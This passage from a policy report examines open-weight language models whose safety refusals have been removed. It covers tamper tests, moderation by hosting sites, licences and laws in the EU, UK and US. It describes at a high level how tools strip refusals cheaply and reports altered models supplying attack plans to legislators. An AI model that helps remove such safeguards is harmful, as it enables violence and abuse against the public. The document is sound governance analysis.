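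Filtering does better under the same calculation. Many people want a model that doesn't refuse, and most of them don't need to know anything about pathogens to make one. Restoring filtered knowledge of biological threats takes dangerous documents and the expertise to choose them. Few hobbyists have these or any reason to seek them out, and a group planning an attack would have good reason to keep its copy private. Both *m* and *q* are therefore probably much smaller for restoring knowledge than for removing refusals, though nobody has measured either. A state or a well-funded group could still restore the knowledge for its own use.

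Delaying tampering also has some value. Heretic's developer altered Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If it took three months instead, defenders would have that time to prepare for what the model can do, and producers of altered models would need another three months for each new model. Casper and colleagues are not sure that current methods can achieve even a useful delay. They estimate that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

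Tamper resistance still has one benefit after someone publishes an altered copy of a model. A hospital or company that retrains the original on its own records may weaken the refusals by accident, and it does not want the altered copy. For such users, a defence needs to withstand only harmless retraining. The filtered models withstood it fully, and CRL did so in part.

### Tamper tests before release

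No defence is reliable, so before publishing a model, a developer needs to know how dangerous other people could make it. Testing the model as released doesn't show this, because refusals hide its capabilities. In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including retraining.

OpenAI's researchers did this by playing an attacker who was technically skilled and could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

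Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it became better at using a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's closed o3 model only once, by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The extra training hardly improved its hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and neither version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

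OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk, a level that in biology means a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company also found that other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to its decision to publish.

This case for release rested on limited ability, since the tests confirmed that the refusals offered almost no resistance to tampering. It gets weaker as models improve, and the researchers expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued. They also saw a problem with comparing each model only with its rivals, because a series of developers could each add a little risk while truthfully saying that their own model changed almost nothing.

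Few developers publish anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of the ten most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, along with those of several image and video generators. Reports for six of the ten language families mentioned curating data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. None of the ten families' reports mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with tamper tests. Developers may do more than they report. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations, and a person close to Meta said the company holds back versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. It is unclear from either statement whether the testers altered the models first.

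The UK AI Security Institute describes worst-case tests with adversarial retraining as a crucial step for open-weight releases. Its safeguards researchers rate audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data as two of the most important measures available. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers evaluate their models' potential for harm before release. Casper and colleagues want developers to publish their methods and results as well as their weights. OpenAI did so, although it had no legal duty to test, and withheld the altered models and the details that would have helped someone copy them.

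A developer could easily game a pass mark alone by choosing a weak attack and stopping it early. Zloczower and colleagues recommend reporting the model's harmfulness and ability together as the attack continues, alongside the same figures for an undefended model. For a model trained on filtered data, the developer would also have to say whether the testers tried to put the removed material back, which OpenAI's testers did not do.

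Buyers could ask for these results too. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain argues that governments should assess models more rigorously before using them in health care, education and other public services. A hospital that plans to train a model on its own notes would learn most from the harmless-retraining test, which shows how many of the model's refusals are likely to remain after that training.

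## Moderation by model hubs, code hosts and registries

After a producer publishes a model with its safeguards removed, the sites that store the files can still make it harder to find or download. Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama all ban some harmful or illegal uploads, but none of their rules prohibits a model just because it doesn't refuse requests.

A host can respond to an altered model in several ways:

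- A label warns visitors but leaves the download in place.
- A restriction on access, such as a required login, slows people down and can leave a record of who took the file.
- Hiding a model from search keeps it from casual visitors, though anyone with the link can still fetch it.
- A host that offers to convert models can refuse altered ones. Lin and colleagues found that some people had compressed uncensored models with a conversion service on Hugging Face itself.
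- Removal takes down the files, and the host can close the owner's account as well.

Even removal doesn't affect the copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy covers models and datasets as well as comments. Uploaders must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use an upload to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the policy kept by the independent archive ConductAtlas. The archive lists this clause under a heading about Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

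Other clauses of the policy apply generally. One bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* also lists bans on terrorist content, any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without explicit consent.

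None of these clauses mentions refusals. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a breach of the policy in itself, but the wording doesn't clearly support this. A general chat model may write malware on request, but it is a stretch to say that it "attempts" to. The duty to minimise risk supports their reading better, because read strictly it might oblige a producer to keep the refusals that cover child abuse and terrorism. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also reserves the right to act on content outside its listed categories as new risks emerge. It could therefore remove altered models without rewriting the policy.

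GitHub's malware rule bans using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". The site explicitly allows dual-use content, which is useful to both defenders and attackers, and assumes that people who post it mean well. If attackers abuse such content very widely, GitHub may put it behind a login or, as a last resort, remove it. It keeps these restrictions temporary where it can, offers an appeal, and doesn't aim to remove every copy.

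This tolerance dates from a dispute in which security researchers had a stake. GitHub began asking for comments on its malware policy in late April 2021, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit* (2021). After a month of public discussion, it added explicit permission for dual-use security work, as GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explains.

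GitHub's other rule bans projects that support or encourage using AI tools to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual media of people without their consent, even if the projects only hint at it. GitHub considers a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links, as well as the help its maintainers give, so it could reach different decisions about two projects with identical code. Heretic can produce models that would comply with requests for such material, but a general-purpose tool doesn't clearly break the rule unless its maintainers promote those uses.

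Ollama's *Terms of Service*, last updated in March 2026, are much less specific. They allow only lawful use and forbid users to "transmit harmful, offensive, or illegal content". They don't define "offensive", which could cover anything from a racist speech to erotic fiction. Ollama can end a user's access for a breach, or for any other reason with notice, but the only removal procedure in the terms is for material that infringes a copyright or trademark.

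| Host | Lack of refusals | Harmful purpose | Illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No ban | Bans malicious code, terrorist content and sexual content without consent | Banned |
| GitHub | No ban | Bans direct support for attacks, and AI projects meant for three kinds of abuse | Bans several kinds, including child sexual abuse material |
| Ollama | No ban | Bans "harmful" content in general terms | Banned |

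GitHub also runs npm, a registry from which programmers install ready-made code, and regards it as a place for installing and running code, "not for research". Ollama could make the same distinction, because a model registry serves much the same purpose. Anyone who wants to study an altered model can get it from a hub, which weakens the research argument for listing it in Ollama's registry.

### How the hosts apply their rules

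Lin and colleagues found that 1,916 of their 11,598 uncensored models, or 16.52%, carried Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the label is a tag in the repository's metadata that an owner can add voluntarily. It shows visitors a warning and removes nothing. The 16.52% is therefore not a rate of enforcement, although Lin and colleagues took the label to mean that Hugging Face had identified those models as breaking its policy.

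Hugging Face did not necessarily overlook the other 83%. The label is about suitable audiences, and an altered model meant for programming may have nothing adult on its page. But the label does seem to be missing from many pages where it belongs. Makers described 3,446 of the models as suited to adult role-play, and at least 1,530 of these would have had no label even if every label had gone to a model in this group.

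Hugging Face mostly waits for complaints about such models. Its *Moderation* page explains that a visitor can report a repository as an ethical or legal problem, which opens a public discussion. The company wants owners and users to settle disputes between themselves, and in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) it promised to intervene "only when necessary". Public reports let others check the complaint, but a woman who finds a deepfake model of herself may not want to discuss it in public.

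Hugging Face automatically scans uploads for malicious code through a partner company, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scans protect people's computers from malicious files but don't test what a model will write.

Hugging Face has not always removed models consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an early case in which the site took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder removed one of them, citing impersonation without consent, but models that did the same with Joe Biden stayed up. Transformer later found dozens of models made for generating pornographic images of female celebrities. Their file names stated this purpose, so it was clear without testing that they broke the rules.

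Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the applications that run on its own servers. In June 2026, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit material, and none checked users' requests. The review covered only the Spaces' own code, so it would have missed any filter that Hugging Face applies separately. Still, AI Forensics' own Spaces received a steady stream of requests to undress people. Hugging Face could screen such requests as the operator of a closed model does, but it can't screen requests to a model running on someone's laptop.

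When the Financial Times asked GitHub about Heretic in May 2026, GitHub said that it bans content that directly supports active attacks, but that source code with potential uses in malware has "educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community", as The Irish Times reported. That argument works well for exploit code, which defenders study to fix the underlying flaw, but less well for Heretic, which produces an altered model. Researchers have reasons to remove refusals, as OpenAI did to test gpt-oss, but GitHub didn't make that argument. The security company Alice hadn't told GitHub about its findings before giving them to the Financial Times, so GitHub's reply may not reflect a careful review of the tool.

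In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). In the announcement, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised an open platform for models "from every model builder" and said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he set out no policy on altered models. Nvidia still aims to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

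*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The inquiry concerns competition, but it is relevant to moderation because, if one site distributes most open models, its owner's decision to remove a model matters far more than the same decision by a smaller host.

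### Whether takedowns reduce access

10a Labs argues that models remain available after their producer's page is removed, because other accounts already hold copies. This is very plausible for popular models. One producer's originals have about nine copies each, which would stay up if the originals were deleted. But a takedown could end the public supply of a model that nobody has copied.

The study's main example is a repackager whose account held 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total. The profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face sometime after data collection ended in early March 2026, which shows that a large part of the supply can vanish from a hub within months. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account, which could have been Hugging Face or the owner. It says the models persist as copies elsewhere but doesn't say how many of the 936 remained available in a similar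 format, so the case doesn't establish that access survived.

Someone could check this fairly easily by taking the list of 936 copies, looking for another compressed version of each model on Hugging Face and other sites, and comparing downloads of those versions before and after the account disappeared. Nobody appears to have published such a check.

The three largest repackagers made 52% of all the copies, so 10a Labs suggests that action at this level would have more effect than action against producers. How much more depends on duplicates. Suppose a model has *c* compressed copies, and each copy has a 52% chance of belonging to one of the three accounts, independently of the others. The chance that closing all three would remove every copy is:

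0.52^*c*

If each copy of a model has a 52% chance of being removed, independently of the others, the chance of losing every copy is 27% for a model with two copies and about 0.3% for a model with nine. Removing half the copies would therefore leave most of the widely copied models available in at least one format ready to run on a home computer.

This calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful. A repackager may upload the same model in two formats, and removing the account would remove both, so the immediate losses could be larger. Over time they could be smaller, because the uncompressed originals would remain and someone else could convert them. Closing the largest account would at least end its request service, and new models might then take longer to reach home users.

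Lin and colleagues searched five other sites and found copies of 3,826 of the Hugging Face models, a third of the total.

| Site | Uncensored models also found on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 |
| ModelScope | 1,670 |
| Kaggle | 83 |
| John Snow Labs | 78 |
| WiseModel | 1 |

These figures add up to 4,305, only 479 more than the number of distinct models, so at least 3,347 of the models, or 87%, were on just one of the five sites. If Hugging Face and that site both removed such a model, it would be gone from all six. However, the search matched authors and names, so it would have missed renamed copies, and it didn't cover Ollama's registry or private collections.

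Cooperation between hosts is possible. Lin and colleagues sent their findings to Hugging Face and the five other sites. OpenCSG and WiseModel welcomed the findings and committed to improving their services. OpenCSG's response matters more because it held most of the copies, but the study doesn't report whether either site later removed any.

The best-documented takedown concerns image models. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced that it would ban models of real people and gave uploaders a short time before removing them. Users had already begun organising an archive on Discord, a chat service. They moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face and built an index of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

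Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 35,000 deepfake models, mainly on Civitai. If that count and the archive's 5,000 cover roughly the same population, about six in seven didn't reappear in the archive, so the episode was less of a failure than people often say. It did fail the women depicted in those 5,000 models. Some of the other models will have gone elsewhere, and the archivists probably saved the most popular ones first. The advance notice also gave them time to work. A host that removed files first and explained afterwards would lose fewer to archiving, but it would disadvantage owners with a fair objection.

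People can also recreate language models that a host has removed. Anyone with Heretic and suitable hardware can make a new altered copy of a small model in minutes. A host can use digital fingerprints of the files it removes to block exact re-uploads, but compressing or editing the model again produces a file with a different fingerprint.

A takedown is unlikely to stop someone who knows how to convert a model, but it could have more effect on people who take whichever model is easiest to get. 10a Labs attributes one altered model family's popularity with programmers mainly to its listing in Ollama's registry. If that is right, delisting the family would deter some programmers even if every file stayed on Hugging Face, though others would spend a few more minutes and get it there. Ollama hasn't published an experiment that tests this. Comparing the number of new applications using the family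 before and after a delisting would give good evidence of whether it deters programmers.

### What removal costs

Every quick method a host can use to find altered models produces errors. About 30% of 10a Labs' search results were false positives, so a host that deleted every result would have removed about three unrelated repositories for every seven relevant ones.

The program that Lin and colleagues built to trace models through their parents and training data is far better, with about 99% accuracy on labelled examples. Even so, it would wrongly flag many unaltered models if it were run on a whole hub. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models, and 10a Labs found about 12,000 altered ones, or 0.4%, including copies and merges. If the program wrongly flagged 1.15% of the rest, as its error rate on the labelled examples suggests, it would flag about 34,000 unaltered models along with the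 12,000 altered ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The true error rate on ordinary models might be higher or lower, because the labelled examples weren't typical of the whole hub.

The program wrongly flagged Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had trained for safety. Lin and colleagues blame disclaimers like the one in the model's description, which warned of risks in its output. A host that relied on such a program would penalise developers for honest warnings. It would also miss models whose producers said nothing about them, because the program has little information to use without a description or a stated parent. Producers could evade the program with even less effort by changing a model's name to avoid a keyword.

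Running the models would be more reliable. Lin and colleagues estimate that each one takes at least 10 minutes to install, which they consider impractical for a whole hub. At 10 minutes each, 3 million models would take 500,000 hours. But a host could run only candidates chosen by keywords and parentage. The 17,727 candidates in 10a Labs' search would take about 3,000 hours, or around $9,000 at an illustrative $3 an hour. Large models would cost more and the test itself would add time, but a company worth billions could afford it.

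A test of refusals would still flag models with legitimate uses. Lin and colleagues classify 1,390 of the models they studied as built for professional work such as programming, medical advice and offensive security. Companies openly published some of the security models as products for people paid to find weaknesses. The test would also flag copies that researchers share so others can repeat a study.

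Adapters are harder to judge than full models because a host must first work out which model an adapter belongs to, then load the two together and test the combination. In Lin and colleagues' study, makers described how they trained 562 of the models. Of these, 523 were made with methods that adjust only a small part of a model, a change that a producer can publish as an adapter. The description of an image-model adapter may contain only a person's name.

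The third-largest repackager converts models of every kind, so closing its account would also delete over 25,000 other models that people may depend on. Removing individual models would be fairer, but someone would have to review them.

Displacement creates problems for researchers as well as moderators. Nearly everything known about the number of safety-removed models, their makers and their downloads comes from public pages on Hugging Face and GitHub. If strict removal sent producers to private chats and underground forums, fewer people would come across the models by accident, but nobody could count how many models there were. A larger share of the remaining users would probably have criminal aims.

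### A rule about refusals or a rule about purpose

Hosts now judge uploads mainly by purpose and content, but they could instead ban any model that someone has modified to stop refusing requests. Two examples show how differently these rules would work.

If a criminal court published an altered model like the one researchers made for summarising evidence, a rule against models with their refusals removed would exclude it, even though the court wanted only accurate summaries of violent crimes. The model would be allowed under a rule based on purpose. But the same edit also made the researchers' model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and stating a lawful purpose in the description would not restrict how others used the court's model after downloading it.

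Suppose someone uploads an adapter that teaches an image model a real woman's face, and advertises it for making sexual pictures. A rule about removing refusals wouldn't apply, because the image model never had any. The upload would clearly break a rule about purpose, and both Hugging Face and GitHub already forbid it. If the uploader gives only the woman's name, the purpose is harder to prove, but a host can still ask whether she agreed.

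A model's purpose is the better ground for removing it. This standard covers deepfake models, for which the evidence linking open-weight models to abuse of real people is strongest, and it lets courts and security testers keep the models they use. It works poorly for general-purpose altered models with neutral descriptions, which make up much of the supply.

If tests show a loss of refusals in one of those models, the host could keep it up but require a login, leave it out of search results and decline to convert it. Mistakes would then do less harm, since a security tester whose model was wrongly flagged could still share it with colleagues. Criminals could also log in or make their own copy, so the measures would mainly affect casual users.

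A host could require altered models to keep refusing requests on the few subjects where almost nobody has a lawful need for the output, such as sexual material about children. Hugging Face's duty to minimise risk already supports such a rule. Producers would find it difficult to follow with their current tools, because activation editing tends to weaken refusals on every subject at once.

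## Licences and legal duties

A host's rules apply only to files on its own site. A licence should bind people wherever the file goes, and a statute binds them whether or not they agreed to it. Enforcing either one still depends on someone finding the person responsible and having a reason to act.

### How a model licence works

In a model licence, a developer gives other people permission to copy, alter and share a model. The licence rests on the assumption that the developer has legal rights in the weights, usually copyright, that would make copying them without permission unlawful. Permissive licences attach very few conditions. The two most common are the MIT licence and Apache 2.0, which programmers were using long before language models existed.

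A restrictive licence includes an acceptable-use clause, which lists forbidden uses. It usually also has a pass-on clause, which requires anyone who shares the model to do so under the same terms. A termination clause ends the permission of anyone who breaks the rules. If that person keeps copying the model, the developer can in principle sue for infringement.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 licence | Gemma terms, up to Gemma 3 |
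|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | None | Listed in an acceptable-use policy | Listed in a prohibited-use policy |
| Duties when sharing | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Include the licence and mark changed files | Include the licence, show "Built with Llama" and start a new model's name with "Llama" | Include the use restrictions in any agreement with the next person |
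| Termination | No clause | Someone who sues over patents loses the patent permission | Meta may end the licence for a breach | Google may end the licence for a breach |

The MIT licence lets people deal in the software "without restriction". Under Llama 4's policy, by contrast, users agree not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for a long list of purposes, including terrorism, child exploitation and malicious code. If Meta ends the licence, the user must delete the model.

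Llama 4's policy also forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Someone who removes the model's refusals therefore breaks the terms by making the altered copy, even if nobody uses it. Llama 3.3's policy has the same clause, so the Financial Times reporters who removed that model's safeguards may have broken it. The clause makes no exception for journalism or safety research.

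### The move towards permissive terms

In 2025 and 2026, most leading developers of open-weight models dropped their use restrictions or published new models without any.

| Developer | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Own licence with use restrictions (V3, December 2024) | MIT (R1, January 2025) |
| Alibaba | Own licence for some sizes (Qwen2.5, September 2024) | Apache 2.0 for every size (Qwen3, April 2025) |
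| OpenAI | No recent open-weight language model | Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, August 2025) |
| Google | Own terms with use restrictions (Gemma 3, March 2025) | Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4, April 2026) |
| Meta | Own licence with use restrictions (Llama 3.3, December 2024) | Own licence with use restrictions (Llama 4, April 2025) |

Some newer licences keep a condition unrelated to harm. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 under an MIT licence with one added term, which requires very large commercial services to display the model's name. OpenAI publishes a short usage policy with gpt-oss, but under it users agree only to obey the law, which they were already required to do.

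Heretic's developer altered Gemma 4, whose licence has no terms about refusals. The same edit to Gemma 3 would have raised the question of whether it breached Google's terms. The way altered models spread suggests that the old clauses were seldom effective, so dropping them probably reduced safety very little.

### One altered model and its licence

The role-play application with more than 14,000 active users offers an altered copy of Llama 3 8B, which Meta published in April 2024 under a restrictive licence. Anyone who downloads the original from Meta's page on Hugging Face must first accept the terms. The altered copy's producer published it on a different page. Meta's licence requires the name of any model made from Llama 3 to begin with "Llama 3", but the copy's name does not.

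The copy was then converted to GGUF, a format in which the licence field is optional. Finally, the application's operator offered the model to customers as "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues interpret the new name as an attempt to hide the model's origin. Subscribers who chat with the model have agreed to the operator's terms but may never have seen Meta's.

Meta would probably find the operator more easily than the producer. The operator sells memberships for $19.99 to $99.99 a month, so it has payment records and stands to lose income. Producers and repackagers often use account names that don't reveal their legal identities, and many earn nothing from their models.

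Licence terms can be hard to enforce for ordinary open-weight models too. Of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, 33.8% were of models published by unaffiliated individuals, according to Longpre and colleagues. Another 23.8% were of models published by international and online groups, which have no single home country. A developer that wanted to enforce its terms against these uploaders would often have to work out who they were and which country's courts to use.

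### How often applications break the licence

Lin and colleagues read the licences of the 98 uncensored models used by the 52 websites in their study. The licences of 25 models (25.5%) barred commercial use. The researchers concluded that all 25 websites (48%) using at least one of these models were breaking the licence terms.

These breaches concern commercial terms rather than safety, so a website could break a non-commercial licence by charging for harmless stories, while one that sold help with fraud could comply with Apache 2.0. The study did not count breaches of acceptable-use clauses, so the 25.5% figure doesn't measure how common those are.

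The true rate of commercial breaches might be higher, because the count relied on the licence stated for each model and would have missed cases where a producer had replaced a developer's restrictive terms with permissive ones. It might also be lower, because about 29% of the websites offered free access, and if some of these were among the 25, their operators could argue that the use wasn't commercial. Either way, the finding shows that a licence does not stop people from building a business on a model they have no permission to sell.

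### Rights in weights and the lack of lawsuits

A developer that sued would first have to show that it owned rights in the model's weights. A US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and design the training, but an automated calculation sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify for copyright.

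Even if copyright protects model weights, breaking an acceptable-use clause may not infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that players who used a bot in an online game, against its rules, had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright. The rule against bots did not protect any of a copyright owner's rights, such as control over copying. A rule against asking a model for malware looks similar. Breaking a rule against removing safeguards may be more likely to infringe, since it involves making an altered version of the work, which copyright does control.

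If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer must rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who accepted Meta's terms on its download page is bound by them, but someone who got the same file from a repackager, with no licence attached, may not be.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report, that the technical accessibility of weights matters more than their licence terms. Their example is the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbids. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but no lawsuit is known to have followed.

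No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals or for breaking an acceptable-use clause with an altered copy. The closest cases concern other conduct. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading leaked LLaMA weights. GitHub took the page down, and no court considered whether Meta owned a copyright. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that sold access to its OpenAI service with the safeguards bypassed. Microsoft could rely on computer-crime law because the defendants had used stolen customer credentials, and it had records from its own servers. A developer whose open weights are altered has neither that legal claim nor such records.

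A developer also has reasons not to sue over a breach of its licence. The defendant may be a hobbyist with no money, other copies would stay online, and the court might rule that weights have no copyright, which would weaken every licence the developer has issued. A developer that publishes weights to attract programmers may also not want to be seen suing one. Licences do little to restrain anonymous producers, but they are still useful against large companies, which have lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect, and they give a host grounds for removing a model when the developer complains.

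### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, a category that includes most large language models. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

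A developer that publishes its weights can skip the first two duties if its licence is free and open. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that cap the number of users, and Llama 4's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission. A permissive licence therefore brings a small legal benefit in Europe, which may have encouraged some developers to choose one.

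The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice states that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It places more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

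The guidelines also say when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. As a rule, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. A common estimate of training computing is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. Retraining the whole model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

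People who remove a model's safeguards will almost never become providers under this rule. Many would fall outside the Act anyway, because it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The rule makes sense for a small company that adapts a model to its own documents and could not reasonably take on a developer's paperwork. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, because a very small change can remove a safeguard that took months to build.

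### UK law on tools for child sexual abuse images

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Earlier laws already covered the images themselves, including realistic ones made by computer.

An adapter trained to produce such images clearly falls within the offence, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used it. This helps when records are missing, because police who find the file on a seized computer may have a case even if the owner deleted every picture. The offence also covers everyone from the tool's producer to a person who only possesses it.

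The words "made or adapted" limit the offence. It doesn't cover a general image model merely because the model has no filter and could produce illegal pictures, or a language model merely because someone altered it to stop it refusing requests. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the maker intended, such as the training images, the file's description or messages to other users. This test is close to GitHub's purpose rule, but people who break the law can be imprisoned.

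Testers also need legal protection, since checking whether a model can produce illegal images could be a crime. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to let authorised bodies, including AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, run these tests.

### The US executive order and its voluntary review

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

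The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or government approval for publishing a model. A separate part directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. That part contains no offence specific to altered models.

Officials described the review to AI companies at a White House meeting on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would exclude open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that officials could include open-weight models later if their capabilities increase sharply. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

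Because of the exemption, the government tests models that a developer can withdraw but not those that nobody can recall. Officials showed their power over closed models in June, when an export-control directive forced Anthropic to take two of its most advanced models offline, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

One argument for the exemption is that the best open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, so reviewing closed models gives officials an early view of what open models may soon be able to do. Another is that American open-weight models compete with Chinese ones, whose developers would have little reason to join a voluntary American review. Even if both points are right, testing open-weight models before publication could still be useful, because a review could include the tamper tests that few developers now publish.

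### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

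New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

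California's law treats giving others a model to modify or copy as deploying it, so it has no general exemption for open weights. A large developer that publishes weights must explain how it manages catastrophic risk, but the law does not require a model's refusals to withstand tampering. A company could comply by stating honestly that anyone can remove its model's refusals and that it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

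Many open-weight models fall below the computing threshold. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Newer models have probably used more, but a developer can release a capable model using far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

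The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Most fraud and all individual cases of deepfake abuse fall far below these thresholds. Incident reporting also works badly for a model that runs on a stranger's computer, because the developer may learn of a problem only from the news.

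Federal legislation could override parts of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft from June that would freeze state laws on model development for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have binding federal duties in place of state ones.

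### Demonstrations and bills in Congress

On 22 April 2026, researchers from NCITE, the counterterrorism centre, demonstrated several American and foreign models to House members in a closed-door session, without naming the models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces a Politico report on the session. An ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while an altered one supplied a plan. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds.

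The researchers repeated the demonstration for all of Congress on 1 September (NCITE, 2026). One altered model gave a congressional staffer a plan for an attack and answered yes when the staffer asked whether to carry it out. Many visitors had not known such models existed.

These sessions gave good evidence that altered models answer requests other models refuse and sometimes encourage violence. They gave much weaker evidence that these models add to the danger, because visitors could not check whether a plan would work or compare it with what a web search would find. After the April session, Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, spoke of a "black market", but WYSU points out that people get the models and the removal tools from Hugging Face and GitHub. NCITE's statement that nobody can trace what users ask a local model is too strong, since police may find saved conversations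 on a seized computer.

The bills and drafts that followed mostly concern developers, the country a model comes from, or AI systems that act on their own.

| Proposal (2026) | What it would do | Effect on safety-removed models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (July) | Bar certain AI models from federal use | None on copies outside government |
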